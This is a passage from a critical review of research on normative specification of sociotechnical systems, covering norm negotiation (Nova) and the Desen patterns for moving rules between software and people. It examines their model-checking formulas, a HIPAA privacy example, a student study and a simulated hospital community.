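Stakeholders may also disagree about which norms to adopt. Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021), in *Nova*, treat this as a negotiation. Singh is a co-author, but Ajmeri is not. Each party weights values such as privacy and national security, and a party's software agent revises the other side's latest offer to suit that party's values. The agent can change a norm's type, its conditions, what it covers or who it applies to.

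In one sample negotiation, a government agency asks for unconditional access to patients' records, and the hospital replies with a prohibition. The agency then asks for access only in national security cases, and the hospital offers that access to a single officer. Neither side proposed the resulting norm at the start, and the patients take no part in the negotiation.

Aydoğan and colleagues tested the method by having 16 computer science students negotiate for the agency against software playing the hospital. Each student faced both Nova and a simpler program that conceded one step at a time. The researchers measured social welfare, the average of the two sides' scores on a scale from 0 to 1. For the seven students instructed to secure unrestricted access, it averaged 0.50 with Nova and 0.28 with the simpler program (p = 0.08). For the nine who could accept a narrower norm, it averaged 0.50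 and 0.33 (p = 0.09).

Neither difference is significant at the 95% level, though both effects are large. The nine students with the easier task rated their agreements with Nova significantly higher, at 7.78 out of 10 against 4.56. But the printed instructions told everyone to negotiate with Nova first, so fatigue or practice could also have affected the comparison.

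## Moving rules between people and software: Desen

Kont compares sets of norms, but a designer also has to decide which rules should be norms. Software can log a physician out when she stops typing, or the hospital can hold her accountable for logging out herself. In Desen (Turkish for "pattern"), Kafalı and colleagues add patterns that turn a software control into a norm, or the reverse. They evaluate Desen more fully than Revani or Kont, with a new version of the HIPAA case, a study of 32 students and a simulated community with its own hospital.

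### From specification to model

Desen translates a specification into input for the NuSMV model checker. Each proposition becomes a true-or-false variable with rules for its next value. When a mechanism's enabler holds, the propositions on its add list *may* become true, while those on its delete list *must* become false. For example, under m(logged_in, {access_EHR}, {}), a physician who has logged in may open the record but doesn't have to, and one who hasn't logged in cannot open it.

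Each norm adds a flag that records whether the parties have satisfied it. The flag for a commitment to treat and operate in an emergency turns true once the physician has done both. A prohibition's flag turns true once it is settled that the forbidden event will not happen.

A specification is correct for a requirement r if it meets three conditions. The assumptions must hold in the model, and there must be at least one state in which all the norms are satisfied together. The third condition links the norms to the requirement. As Kafalı and colleagues explain it in prose, the checker looks only at states in which all norms are satisfied, and r must hold on every branch from there. In CTL, the logic of branching futures, that would be roughly:

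AG((sat₁ ∧ sat₂ ∧ … ∧ satₙ) → AF r)

The printed condition instead has a separate formula for each norm:

AG satᵢ → AF r

Testing norms one at a time is too strict. Suppose a record stays private only if neither the hospital's physicians nor the outside physicians disclose it. Two norms, one prohibiting each group from disclosing the record, are sufficient only in combination, so testing each norm separately would reject a good specification.

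The position of AG causes the opposite problem. AG covers only the flag, so the formula means "if this norm is satisfied at every point, r eventually holds". In the NuSMV code in Kafalı and colleagues' manuscript, every flag starts false, so no norm is satisfied at every point. An "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the printed formula, taken literally, holds for any requirement. A designer should use the version in the prose.

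The flags also don't depend on the norms' antecedents. Suppose a hospital authorizes physicians to talk to the family in an emergency and prohibits it at other times. The authorization's flag turns true only if a physician talks to the family, and the prohibition's flag only if no physician ever does. Both flags can't be true in the same state, so this sensible pair of norms fails the second condition.

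A similar problem affects Kafalı and colleagues' claim about norm strength, the ordering that Desen shares with Revani. They write that satisfying a stronger norm also satisfies all weaker versions. This is true of commitments and prohibitions, but not of authorizations as the code treats them. In their example, permission to treat "own or other patients" is stronger than permission to treat "own patients". A physician who treats only other physicians' patients satisfies the stronger authorization but not the weaker one. The claim would hold if the flag recorded that she was free to treat each group, whether or not she did.

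### The patterns

Desen keeps Revani's patterns, with expansion renamed *Grant*, and adds several more:

| Purpose | Patterns | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a norm | Liability, Grant, Denial | A stronger commitment, authorization or prohibition replaces the old one |
| Weaken a norm | Release of liability, Revoke, Accessibility | A weaker commitment, authorization or prohibition replaces the old one |
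| Relax a norm and add a safeguard | Responsibility, Limitation | A new commitment or prohibition accompanies the relaxed norm |
| Start afresh | Spawn | Adds a norm or mechanism |
| Add a second responsible party | Overseer | Someone else commits to the same outcome |
| Adjust software | Enabler, Blocker | Broadens or narrows the condition for a mechanism |
| Move a rule | Normify, Mechanize | Shifts work from software to people, or from people to software |

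*Overseer* makes a second party accountable for the outcome of somebody else's norm. If a physician has committed to logging out, for instance, a ward manager could also commit to the hospital that the session will be closed. For a prohibition, the overseer commits to preventing the forbidden event. The pattern adds no authorization or mechanism, so a manager who cannot close the session would still be accountable if it stays open.

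In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that naming a safety lead with authority to change any part of the work helped teams of AI agents behave more like a single agent. This worked most reliably when a coordinating agent also wrote a safety specification. They did not test Desen, whose Overseer pattern does not provide the authority that the safety lead had.

### Normify: from software to people

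Suppose the hospital's computers log physicians out after 15 minutes of inactivity, which Desen writes as m(inactive_15, {}, {logged_in}). *Normify* makes three changes:

1. It replaces the mechanism with m(inactive_120, {}, {logged_in}), so the timeout is now two hours.
2. It adds c(physician, hospital, unattended, ¬logged_in), a commitment to be logged out whenever the computer is unattended.
3. It adds the assumption that the physician is trustworthy, meaning that she keeps this commitment.

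This spares the physician the interruptions and workarounds that a short timeout causes. But if she forgets to log out, the record can stay open for two hours instead of 15 minutes. The third change excludes this case from the model, so a designer who wants to see the risk has to drop the assumption.

The printed rule for Normify mistakenly requires the old enabler to entail the new one, but 15 minutes of inactivity does not entail two hours of it. The new enabler entails the old one instead, as it should in any pattern that makes a restriction apply less often.

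### Mechanize: from people to software

*Mechanize* replaces a commitment or prohibition with a mechanism and then prohibits tampering with the mechanism. Kafalı and colleagues mention a breach in 2010 that exposed more than 300,000 patient records because someone had failed to erase a photocopier's cache, its store of temporary copies. In their worked example, physicians have committed to clearing the cache after using a public computer:

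c(physician, hospital, public_computer, clear_cache)

The hospital installs a plugin to do this automatically, and adds a ban on removing it:

m(public_computer, {clear_cache}, {})
p(physician, hospital, public_computer, remove_plugin)

Physicians still have to follow a rule, but an easier one. They only have to leave the plugin alone instead of remembering the cache every time.

However, the model does not quite capture the automation. Because "clear_cache" is on the add list, the translation allows it to happen but does not require it. The plugin as written therefore does not guarantee a clean cache, which the original commitment did if physicians kept it. A designer could fix this by putting a proposition such as "cached_data" on the delete list, since the translation makes deletions automatic.

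### Two ways to repair the HIPAA specification

Kafalı and colleagues treat revision as a planning problem. The planner starts from a faulty specification, applies one pattern at a time, and runs the model checker after each step until all the requirements hold. The number of options grows quickly. If an authorization has two conditions and ten other propositions are available, the Grant pattern alone can relax it in 22 ways, by dropping either condition, adding one of ten alternative conditions, or adding one of ten permitted acts.

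The HIPAA example has three requirements. Physicians must not share PHI with third parties without the patient's consent (R-Disclose), but in a national emergency they must be able to share it with the family without consent (R-Share). Patients must be able to request confidential communications in ordinary times, but these must stop in an emergency (R-Communication).

The initial specification has a single broad prohibition against physicians sharing PHI with third parties, outside physicians or the family without consent. This satisfies R-Disclose but makes no exception for R-Share. R-Communication fails because patients may request confidentiality at any time.

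The first repair relies on norms:

1. Accessibility splits the prohibition into three, and the bans on telling outside physicians and the family no longer apply in an emergency.
2. Outside physicians could now pass on what they learn, so Limitation prohibits them from sharing PHI with third parties.
3. Revoke restricts the patient's authorization to request confidentiality to ordinary times.

The second relies more on software:

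1. Mechanize removes the broad prohibition and adds a mechanism that blocks all three kinds of sharing without consent. It could be a plugin that stops physicians from copying or downloading what is on their screens.
2. Limitation adds the same ban on outside physicians, in case the software fails.
3. Blocker changes the mechanism that cancels a patient's consent when she requests confidentiality, so that it no longer does so in an emergency.

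Kafalı and colleagues compare the repairs using two heuristics: implementing a mechanism costs more than enforcing a norm, and a norm violation carries more risk than a mechanism malfunction. The norm-based repair is therefore rated cheaper but riskier. They assume both heuristics without measuring cost or risk. Neither heuristic depends on what a rule protects, so breaking a rule about cache clearing counts the same as breaking one about publishing records.

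The comparison also assumes that both repairs work, but the software-based one blocks the sharing that R-Share is meant to allow. It blocks sharing whenever there is no consent, and the example assumes that patients cannot consent in an emergency. A diagram in the manuscript combines the two repairs and marks R-Share as satisfied even with this block in place. The designer could instead apply the block on telling the family and outside physicians only when there is no emergency.

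Removing the prohibition creates another gap, because the plugin cannot stop a physician from talking. After the software-based repair, one of the hospital's own physicians could repeat a diagnosis to a reporter without violating any norm. The prohibition should have stayed alongside the plugin.

The last step is weak in both repairs. Withdrawing an authorization does not forbid patients from requesting confidentiality, and Blocker protects consent that patients cannot give in an emergency. Both repairs also depend on the assumption that physicians and outside physicians are trustworthy, so they show what the rules achieve when everybody follows them.

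### The student study

Kafalı and colleagues chose 32 graduate computer science students from 68 who responded to an advertisement, and divided them into two groups with similar experience. Both groups had the same tutorial on norms, including a basic explanation of how to refine them. The Desen group also received a guide to patterns.

The students worked with pen and paper on three scenarios: patient privacy, hospital security and room access in a university building. Kafalı and Ajmeri wrote the model solutions and marked the answers. Coverage is the share of the model solution's norms that a student stated, and correctness is the share of the student's norms that appear in the model solution.

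| Participants | Measure | Desen | Control | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Coverage | 65% | 62% | 0.66 |
| All | Correctness | 67% | 62% | 0.55 |
| No knowledge of norms | Coverage | 75% | 61% | 0.15 |
| No knowledge of norms | Correctness | 78% | 58% | 0.03 |
| No industry experience in conceptual modelling | Coverage | 76% | 56% | 0.09 |
| No industry experience in conceptual modelling | Correctness | 79% | 57% | 0.048 |

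The patterns made no significant difference over all participants. The article's text reports significant gains for inexperienced students without separating the two measures, but only the gains in correctness reached the 5% level. Even those gains are fragile, because about 40% of participants, roughly a dozen people across both groups, were unfamiliar with norms. Correcting for just the six tests in the table would also lower the cutoff to about 0.008, and neither gain would pass.

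The Desen group took slightly longer, 63 minutes on average against 58, mostly because they needed more time in the first phase to learn the patterns. They rated the patterns 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness.

The guide covered only five patterns, all from Revani: release of liability, expansion, accessibility, responsibility and limitation. The study therefore provides no evidence on Normify, Mechanize or Overseer. It also cannot show that norms are a good way to capture requirements, as Kafalı and colleagues suggest, because both groups used norms.

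### The simulated community

The simulation has 100 residents and one hospital. At each time step, a resident may fall ill, and an outbreak may make all new illnesses critical. A physician can treat one critical patient or three non-critical patients at a time. Critical patients need three steps to recover, but have a 25% chance of recovering in two if their family knows about the illness. When the community's average health falls below 75 out of 100, the community declares an emergency and the hospital calls in outside physicians.

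Kafalı and colleagues compared five specifications. The first uses only norms, and the second uses only software. In the third, a hybrid, software prevents physicians from publishing PHI online, and norms govern sharing with outside physicians and the family. The other two come from the student study, one from each group.

They ran each specification three times, for 10,000 steps, in each of eight settings. The settings combine high and low values for the number of physicians, the rate of illness and outbreaks, and reliability. For the all-software design, reliability means that the mechanisms are available 70% or 90% of the time. For the others, it means that outside physicians comply with the norms 70% or 90% of the time. The researchers chose these figures themselves. The main table gives these averages:

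| Specification | Unauthorized disclosures | Life sustenance (residents alive) | Social welfare (average health) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms only | 0.97 | 56.91 | 44.97 |
| Software only | None | 34.48 | 28.11 |
| Hybrid | 0.19 | 59.15 | 46.65 |
| Students with patterns | 0.95 | 61.71 | 48.75 |
| Students without patterns | 0.97 | 57.63 | 45.55 |

The appendix swaps the labels on the last two columns, so it is unclear whether the design by students with patterns kept about 62 or about 49 residents alive. The ranking is the same either way.

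The hybrid had significantly fewer disclosures than the norms-only design and the design students made without patterns. The set-up nearly guarantees this, since the hybrid's software blocks online publication. Mechanism availability varies only in the all-software design, so the hybrid's block appears never to fail.

An overall test also found differences in survival and welfare, but no two designs differed significantly after correction. The all-software design had the lowest average survival and welfare because treatment of critically ill patients failed when a mechanism was unavailable. This result fits poorly with the heuristic that a malfunctioning mechanism is less risky than a broken norm.

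The design by students working with patterns, which the article calls "Desen", had the highest averages for survival and welfare. Kafalı and colleagues attribute this to a commitment that requires physicians to contact the family in an emergency, which gives patients a chance of faster recovery. In the other student design, physicians wait for the family to ask. The commitment goes beyond the stated requirement, under which physicians *may* tell the family.

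This design is also not typical of what the pattern group produced. Nine of the group's solutions were accurate enough to qualify, but the researchers discarded the five that did not use the patterns. They built the design from the remaining four, adding the commitment because it appeared in at least two of them.

The resulting specification also contradicts itself. It authorizes physicians to share PHI with the family at all times but prohibits them from doing so outside emergencies. Kont would reject the pair as inconsistent, and the article does not explain which norm the simulated physicians follow.
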